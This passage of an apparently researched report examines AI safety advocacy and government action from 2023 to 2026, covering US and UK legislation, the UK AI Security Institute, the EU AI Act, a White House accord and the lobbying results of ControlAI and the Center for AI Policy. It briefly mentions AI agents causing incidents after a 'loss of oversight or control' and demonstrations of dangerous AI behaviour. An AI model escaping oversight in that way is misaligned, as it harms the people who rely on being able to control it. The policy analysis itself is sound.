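The letter arrived at a bad time for legislation. On the same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Republican senator John Kennedy thought an AI bill would be "impossible" before the November elections. He planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for a smaller bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. Less than a week earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill.

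On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the FRONTIER Act, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. This is close to what the coalition had requested, but Democrats had won control of the House between the coalition's letter and the proposal, so Trahan no longer needed to accept as much preemption to satisfy Republicans. The letter may have helped define what Democrats wanted, and the election gave them more power to insist on it. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

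By then, companies were also asking for federal rules. OpenAI proposed a single national system that would incorporate the approach of existing state laws, with federal officials leading the testing of the most advanced models. In 2024 it had also argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, but it now treated state laws as a model for Congress. Critics had also begun to fault the company for supporting regulation rather than resisting it. Fortune (2026) quoted one who thought that costly safety requirements could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had argued in its 2025 letter to Newsom that start-ups should not carry the same burdens as large companies.

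Bernie Sanders went much further than the coalition. His bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and in early December he told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. Other legislators were discussing federal standards, continuous evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. They had not agreed on preemption or on whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Sanders's proposal might make these measures look moderate, but by December there was no sign that it had won them more votes.

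A presidential veto remained the largest obstacle to a strong law. Wiblin doubted that Congress could override one and suggested ways to make progress without an override. Congress could pass measures with broad bipartisan support, such as stronger controls on chip exports. Senators could question nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees could make company employees testify under oath about unpublished safety tests. Congress could also add AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of preemption can do the same, as they did in 2025 when they put the moratorium into the budget.

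## Case studies of work inside governments

Governments can also act on AI without passing a law, for example when a prime minister sets up an institute or a president signs an order. Only a few people take part in such decisions, so an adviser with access to them can have a lot of influence. From 2023 on, people from the AI safety field advised governments or joined their staff. Only some of their work survived a change of leader.

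### The UK's summit and institute

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" because hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed the statement on extinction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also briefed Sunak privately that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hassabis had signed the statement too, so even a complete record of Sunak's meetings might not show whether public or private warnings influenced him.

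The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over from a taskforce he had set up earlier that year. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, companies tested their own models without a common standard, and only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

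The taskforce drew its advisers from a small circle, which led to complaints about conflicts of interest. Byline Times (2023) reported that one of them, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was also advising the foundation Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Few people in 2023 knew how to test frontier models, and many of them had learned at the companies or at non-profits with the same donors, so the government could hardly have avoided such ties altogether. But the department in charge did not respond when the newspaper asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

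After leaving office, Sunak asked ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, for advice about a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025). The post is not evidence that he favoured the company as prime minister.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute, although official interest in safety was fading. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the UK and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration. The UK then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

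The new name suggests how the institute survived. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises advocates to seek measures that reduce AI risk and also genuinely serve a government's other aims. Her examples include institutes like the UK's, which can help ministers spot useful applications of AI as well as threats to national security. These benefits gave a government that cared little about extinction reasons to fund the institute. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

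When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him about the growing risks of AI. He then told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

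In September Burnham's government had turned down the superintelligence bill that more than 70 MPs and peers supported, so the institute's officials may have succeeded where the parliamentarians had failed. But Burnham may also have been influenced by a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which made the danger concrete, and by his conversations with Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He still did not adopt the ban that the parliamentarians wanted.

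The UK's AI Security Institute still cannot compel companies to do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to inspect models among the gaps in British safeguards. The committee wanted a separate regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute needs companies' goodwill to test their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

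### The Biden order and its repeal

In the United States, the Biden administration began by getting seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to promise in July 2023 to follow a set of safeguards. Some of these called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring companies, among other things, to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests.

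RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, helped write President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A senator's hostile letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, quoted Politico reporting that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. The senator added that the order contained all six policies that a senior RAND official had recommended to Congress. A RAND spokesperson said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also defended its role by saying it exists to conduct and share research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

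Written drafts are stronger evidence of influence than a record of meetings, but the match between RAND's advice and the order proves less than the senator implied. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and officials there may have wanted the same policies before RAND recommended them.

By July 2024, federal agencies had completed every task due within 270 days under Biden's executive order on AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Trump revoked the order six months later, on his first day back in office. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct.

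In early May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's advisers were about to adopt many Biden-era policies. Two weeks later, technology billionaires had persuaded him not to sign an executive order on AI. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played key roles, and that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation. In this case private access to Trump seems to have mattered more than support for regulation among his voters, and the people with the best access opposed the order.

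### The congressional fellows

Outside groups can also bring expertise into government by paying for staff. In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

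More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators to develop AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI.

Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Fellows might help write rules that benefited companies close to their donors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that focusing on extinction would distract from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies, since few others could meet the requirements.

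Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not direct them to particular offices. If so, it was training government staff rather than engaging in private advocacy. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

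Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. It also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most, because smaller developers would be exempt. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Several congressional offices said their own members or senior staff made the decisions. One of the three fellows in the offices close to Schumer worked mainly on biotechnology, according to his senator's spokesperson.

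The investigation established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. The most awkward evidence was that Jeff Alstott of RAND had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff members, then emailed other recipients asking them to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished. That is a reasonable excuse for one document, but readers who learn of the email from a journalist may well suspect that there are others.

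Within days of the story, Fortune (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence", and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked most of the city's new AI policy groups to the same movement, effective altruism. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The same article cautions that officials' links to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated their opinions. A year later Cruz led the attempt to block state AI laws. He had other reasons, but the fellowships had given him an argument against the field.

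In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter recalled Holly Elmore's claim that funders avoided paying for public campaigns because these might jeopardise their influence inside government. If she was right, some public work never took place because funders wanted to protect their private access.

The fellows may have a more lasting effect than any policy because their knowledge, unlike an executive order, does not end with an administration. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and staying in these jobs does not show what fellows achieve in them.

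### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, when it came out in April 2021. It contained no duties for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied to add some. EU governments began drafting such rules in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Public excitement about chatbots therefore cannot have been the only reason for the rules, but the timing doesn't show that the institute was responsible.

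The rules on general-purpose AI were almost dropped in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that the companies regulate themselves. The French start-up Mistral, which had a former digital minister among its advisers, lobbied against binding rules. The European Parliament insisted on them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, who usually prefers working with the executive, acknowledges that there would have been no such rules without the Parliament.

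The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to document their general-purpose models and summarise the data they trained them on. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and advocacy groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

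These duties began in August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to start issuing fines a year later, up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect of the law in late 2026 therefore depended largely on officials. Segerie thinks its success will depend on the work of the AI Office, which supervises the models, and on the Commission's willingness to fine companies during a geopolitical crisis. He also says that the act does not cover military systems or models that companies use only internally, which leaves those to executive decisions.

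### How a private adviser works

Segerie's account of CeSIA is unusually detailed about work that normally leaves few traces. His "useful assistant" first answers an official's current questions, then earns trust, and only then raises catastrophic risk. The early help often shows officials that they can act without political risk. For example, CeSIA tells them about a poll it commissioned, in which French people favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one.

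Segerie estimates that about 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to outsiders and consists of memos and letters to a single policymaker. He describes its website as a showcase that doesn't reflect what its staff do each day. CeSIA once examined who responded to its LinkedIn posts and found that the vast majority were already part of its community; only direct messages had reached policymakers.

His clearest example of a result is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a list of questions that AI companies answer in public. It began in the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Besides the questions about whistleblower protection, CeSIA says that it added one about thresholds, which asks at what point a severe risk would be unreasonable without measures to reduce it. A company that answers this question has to commit to a limit or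 visibly avoid doing so. But answering is voluntary, and the framework sets no limit of its own.

A colleague who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes it claimed partial credit for. He also objected that invisible work has no "correction loop", because nobody criticises a bad memo in public and its author may never learn to write a better one.

Segerie replied that he had never claimed to know how much CeSIA contributed overall. He edited his post to make clear that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the decisions he listed, and pointed to specific changes that outsiders could check, now or soon, including those in the Hiroshima framework. This partly answers the question about credit, since anyone can read the framework and OECD staff could confirm who suggested what. Outsiders still can't judge the memos this way. Segerie worries that donors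 give too little to work they cannot see, but donors also have no easy way to tell whether such work is good. CeSIA could reduce the problem by having outside experts review its memos before it sends them, or by publishing them after a decision.

### How long the results last

An executive decision lasts only as long as each new leader wants to keep it. Biden's order could be revoked as soon as he left office, while the UK institute has lasted because prime ministers from two parties found uses for it. Laws are harder to remove. Opponents of SB 53 would need California's legislature, and normally its governor, to repeal it, or Congress to override it with a federal law. Weakening the AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and most EU governments.

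But laws usually take longer than executive action. More than five years passed between the first draft of the AI Act and the date when the Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models, while US agencies finished a long list of tasks in the first nine months of Biden's executive order on AI. An advocate who expects dangerous systems within a few years could reasonably prefer an executive measure now, even though it is easier to reverse than a law. Executive bodies can also help prepare for laws. The MPs who called for a new British regulator wanted the existing institute to supply the regulator's technical evidence.

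Personal access can end even sooner than the policies it helps to produce. Segerie concedes that access to the executive "most likely evaporates on election day". Hassabis is an exception. He briefed Sunak in 2023, was the guest at a cabinet meeting under Keir Starmer in November 2024, according to the New Statesman, and spoke to Burnham two years later. But he has a Nobel Prize and the backing of a leading AI company, and no advocacy group has either.

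### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
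- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force and no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. It has no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

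Even so, the six companies agreed to outside audits, which advocates had failed to get into California law. Wiener had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. The companies may have agreed because nobody could enforce the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had also offered to admit outside evaluators earlier that month, so the accord added little to their commitments. The signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Advocates could quote that sentence to the companies when Congress next considers a bill.

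The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to deadlines for their earlier promises: they would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders should be able to learn whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor finds, because under the accord the reports go to the company's own board and nobody has to publish them.

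## What advocacy groups report about their meetings with legislators

Two AI safety groups have published counts of their private meetings with legislators and staff: ControlAI, which works mainly in the UK, and the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress until it closed in 2025.

Advocacy groups' reports mix their own activity, such as briefings, with legislators' stated support and changes in policy. A group can hold hundreds of briefings without persuading anyone. When legislators show support by signing a public statement, outsiders can check it because the names are public. Policy changes only when a legislature or government acts differently, for example by passing a law.

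### From an email to a signature

ControlAI's adviser García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow, and then began writing to others as well. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. She kept following up because she thought success often depends on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

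Most of the people she met knew little about AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, largely from using chatbots for simple tasks.

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez discounted compliments and looked for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. The most important action was signing ControlAI's statement, the public stance that its Direct Institutional Plan asks for.

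By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5%, according to lgonza (2026). Practice may explain part of the rise. García Martínez (2026) also recalls, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that signing was riskier for the first supporters because nobody had gone before them. She adds that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development had made the subject harder to ignore. The two rates may also cover different people, since the later one leaves out anyone who signed before a meeting or without one.

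Neither rate shows how a typical parliamentarian would respond, because people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could learn more by choosing at random which parliamentarians to approach first, then comparing them with those it had not yet approached.

### How many signatures each adviser obtained

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 were in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so they could not vote on a bill at Westminster. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, with about three policy advisers doing the work.

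lgonza and a co-author count sixteen months of outreach, starting in December 2024. Three advisers working for sixteen months make four adviser-years, so each adviser obtained about 31 signatories a year. But ControlAI's own pages date the start differently. The group's page on its UK work gives November 2024, while García Martínez writes in one passage that the briefings began in September and in another that systematic briefings began in November. Counting from September gives about 25 signatories per adviser-year.

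The number of staff counted makes a bigger difference. ControlAI employed between nine and fifteen people in this period, and some who never met a parliamentarian helped the advisers by getting press coverage or running the tool that lets citizens email their representatives. Dividing the signatures among twelve employees gives about eight per person per year. That is too low because many of the staff worked on other countries or audiences, but 31 is too high because it leaves out the work of those who helped the advisers.

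Between four and five signatories in ten probably signed without being briefed first. Some of the 160 meetings were follow-ups or were with staff alone. In García Martínez's count to February 2026, 126 of about 150 meetings were first briefings given directly to parliamentarians. If the same share applies to the 160, a rate of 48.5% means briefings produced about 65 of the 125 signatures, and the other 60 came some other way. Even if all 160 had been first briefings, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, and the other 47 would have come without a briefing.

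Emails from the public directly explain only a few of these signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the group thinks led to between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez's account suggests that colleagues mattered more. Once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began making introductions, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. ControlAI can reasonably claim some credit for signatures its supporters obtained, but someone who signs on a colleague's recommendation may know less about the issue than someone who sat through a briefing, and may be less willing to act on it later.

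García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but ControlAI was collecting signatures more slowly. It passed 100 around December 2025, about a year after the systematic briefings began, and added roughly 25 in the next five months, so the rate fell from about eight a month to five. The most receptive parliamentarians may have signed first, and by then the advisers were also spending time on debates and legislation. Interest may also have spread in ways that the number of signatures doesn't measure, since García Martínez says that some parliamentarians became involved before ControlAI had contacted them.

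### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatories was a good result. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that giving it more money was probably one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

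The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, so they are not independent. Their figures for ControlAI came from its impact report, website and staff, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclosed all this, invited criticism and published enough detail for others to redo the comparison. The last column below shows the number of signatures or members divided by the years each campaign had run and by the number of its parliamentary staff.

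| Campaign | What people did | Number | Period | Parliamentary staff | Number per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
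| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 parliamentarians | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion on climate | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus with broad principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
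| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | Signed an online form | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters | 1 year | Unknown | Not comparable |

By this measure, ControlAI and Zero Hour both did well, with similar results. Zero Hour counts only members of the two Westminster chambers. Counted the same way, ControlAI's figure falls from 31 to 23, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. However, Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, and it started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

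The older campaigns look worse partly because of their age. A campaign can recruit quickly at first, but recruitment slows once the willing legislators have joined, and members retire or lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Comparing ControlAI's first sixteen months with forty years of Results UK therefore favours ControlAI. It would be fairer to compare each campaign's first sixteen months.

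The authors also think that ControlAI asked for a greater commitment than most campaigns. They describe the motion that MPs signed for the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, as little more than a list of names. But ControlAI's statement is also a list of names, and it asks the government to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing party policy. Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill, which seems at least as demanding. ControlAI's statement is still unusual for a politician to sign because it mentions extinction, and parliamentary staff and MPs had warned García Martínez that nobody would sign it.

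Superintelligence was a newer subject than climate change or Britain's membership of the EU. The paper points out that when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. But the UK had hosted an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI a year earlier, so ControlAI had something to build on.

The Big Ask had the most influence on legislation. After its launch in May 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 64% of MPs signed the motion. Eighteen months after the launch, the government included a climate change bill in its programme for the coming year, and the bill became law in 2008. The campaign got far fewer signatures per staff member than ControlAI did, and each signature committed an MP to less. Support from a large majority of MPs and many letters from voters may influence a government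 more than stronger commitments from fewer MPs, although the Big Ask also had a coalition of over 100 organisations and a public that already accepted that climate change was a problem.

The paper acknowledges that the People's Pledge also contributed to a bigger change than ControlAI had achieved. All eight campaigns in the sample were well known and relatively successful. Without failed campaigns for comparison, the sample can't show whether recruiting parliamentarians quickly makes a new law more likely.

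### From signatures to parliamentary action

In one of García Martínez's briefings, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do, since being aware of the danger would not fix it. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. His thanks are useful evidence because they come from outside the group. But peers do not vote at the end of such debates. When they raised superintelligence again the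 following week, a minister said the government would legislate "where necessary" and without stifling innovation, according to Hansard.

ControlAI next tried to change a government bill on cyber security. On 18 March Alex Sobel, the MP who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment he had drafted with the group's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government would also have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

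Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored NC12. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, so at most about a quarter of the signatories sponsored the amendment. Some of the others may have agreed with the statement but not with a "kill switch", and some may never have been asked to sponsor it.

lgonza and the co-author describe NC12 as the first time Parliament had considered binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. That overstates what had happened, because proposing an amendment does not mean that the House considers it. On 3 June, Parliament's page for the amendment still said that the House had not considered it and had made no decision, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The Commons finished its work on the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three other amendments, rejected them all and passed the bill without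 NC12 ever coming to a vote, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) recounts.

Lord Clement-Jones, who had signed ControlAI's statement, revived the idea in the Lords by proposing his own "kill switch" amendment. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that peers were calling for such emergency powers. The government refused. It argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

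But on 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment to the same bill. Commentators disagreed about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, considered it too weak because it let the government gather information only after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent had caused an incident. Both articles were opinion pieces, and Miller's company monitors AI agents for businesses.

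This amendment is the closest that ControlAI's parliamentary campaign has come to changing British law, but the group's part in it is unclear. ControlAI's supporters had spent months asking for AI powers in this bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was already "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks when it declined to support Sobel's ban on 8 September. But Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack in July is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The government also rejected the power to shut systems down and chose powers to investigate incidents instead.

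The signatories had asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but by the end of November the government had not proposed a law devoted to it. When asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

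ControlAI's supporters later went further than the statement, which 93 members at Westminster had signed by May. The statement called for regulation, but the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent to Burnham in September called for a ban. By then the Hugging Face attack had made the danger easier to believe, and it is not known how many of the letter's signatories had also signed the statement. Still, the call for a ban lost less support than the warnings about the word "extinction" would have suggested.

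### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has taken the same approach abroad. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, a rate of more than 130 a year, whereas the British advisers averaged about 40 meetings a year each. The Canadian campaign could use explanations that the group had already tested in the UK, and two members of staff attended most British meetings.

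ControlAI's founder, writing as Andrea (2026), says that the group's briefings led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. He testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A hearing takes more of a legislature's time than a signature does, and it puts the arguments on the public record. But only ControlAI itself is cited for the claim that its briefings led to the hearings, and committees had other reasons to be interested in AI by then.

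Legislators themselves were harder to meet in the United States. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, ControlAI met staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, but only 18 members of Congress. In the UK, 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. Many British parliamentarians have only a few staff, and some peers have none, while members of Congress usually have aides who handle policy. These aides can draft a bill or recommend a position, but only a member can publicly endorse one, so the British conversion rate does not predict the results of ControlAI's American meetings.

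The group also counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from over 30,000 people, or about five per person. This figure measures the amount of public advocacy, not its effect. If congressional offices respond as the British ones did, very few messages will directly persuade a legislator, though they may make it easier for an adviser to get a meeting.

### The Center for AI Policy

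The Center for AI Policy worked mostly with congressional staff, holding more than 406 meetings with them in two years. Its eight briefings in Congress, on subjects such as education and cybersecurity, reached over 150 staff. It also arranged an event where AI safety teams demonstrated dangerous behaviour by AI systems to legislators and their aides. The group proposed requiring permits for the most dangerous AI systems, and it also drafted smaller bills it thought Congress might pass, including one to protect whistleblowers.

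The group reported that three congressional offices accepted its suggested edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new authority to agencies that could use it well. An accepted edit is better evidence of influence than a meeting because the group can point to a change in the text. But the edits improve policy only if Congress passes the bills with them intact, and the group did not claim that any of the three had become law.

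The Center for AI Policy's other results are more ambiguous. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases. Those offices evidently thought its support was worth advertising, but they had already decided to introduce the bills. The group also endorsed Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr., who later questioned AI companies about their security commitments in language similar to its candidate questionnaire. He may have borrowed the wording, or he may already have been concerned about the issue, which would also explain why he had completed the questionnaire.

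When asked whether the work had made a difference, one former employee said nobody really knew. He thought the group had mainly been building relationships that would become valuable once Congress was ready to act. That is a reasonable strategy, but it left the group with few results to show after two years, and the group did not continue into a third year.

Mistakes inside the Center for AI Policy partly explain why it ran out of money. It hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee at first mostly blamed donors, but gave the group's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew how donors had made their decisions.

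He still thought donors had set too high a standard for advocacy, which was short of money across the field. The donors feared that a clumsy group could make AI a partisan issue, help pass bad rules or use up the time congressional staff had for AI safety. He replied that AI was becoming political anyway, and that one good meeting could make an office more willing to hold another. He gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who came to the group's demonstration and later attended other events on AI safety.

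Donors' reluctance to fund advocacy cannot be the whole explanation, because some advocacy groups found support. Open Philanthropy backed Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute funded Encode, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to the Center for AI Policy itself more than once. Other donors may have objected to the center's management or to its unusually ambitious request for a permit system. The published accounts do not show which mattered more.

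Donors could also judge ControlAI's progress more easily than the Center for AI Policy's. ControlAI ended its briefings by asking legislators to lend their names publicly, so it could show a growing count of supporters long before any law changed. The Center for AI Policy could point mostly to conversations with aides, who seldom take public positions, and to a few edits to unpublished drafts. Its staff left their internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group, but a successor would have to win the trust of congressional offices again.

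## Records of money and access

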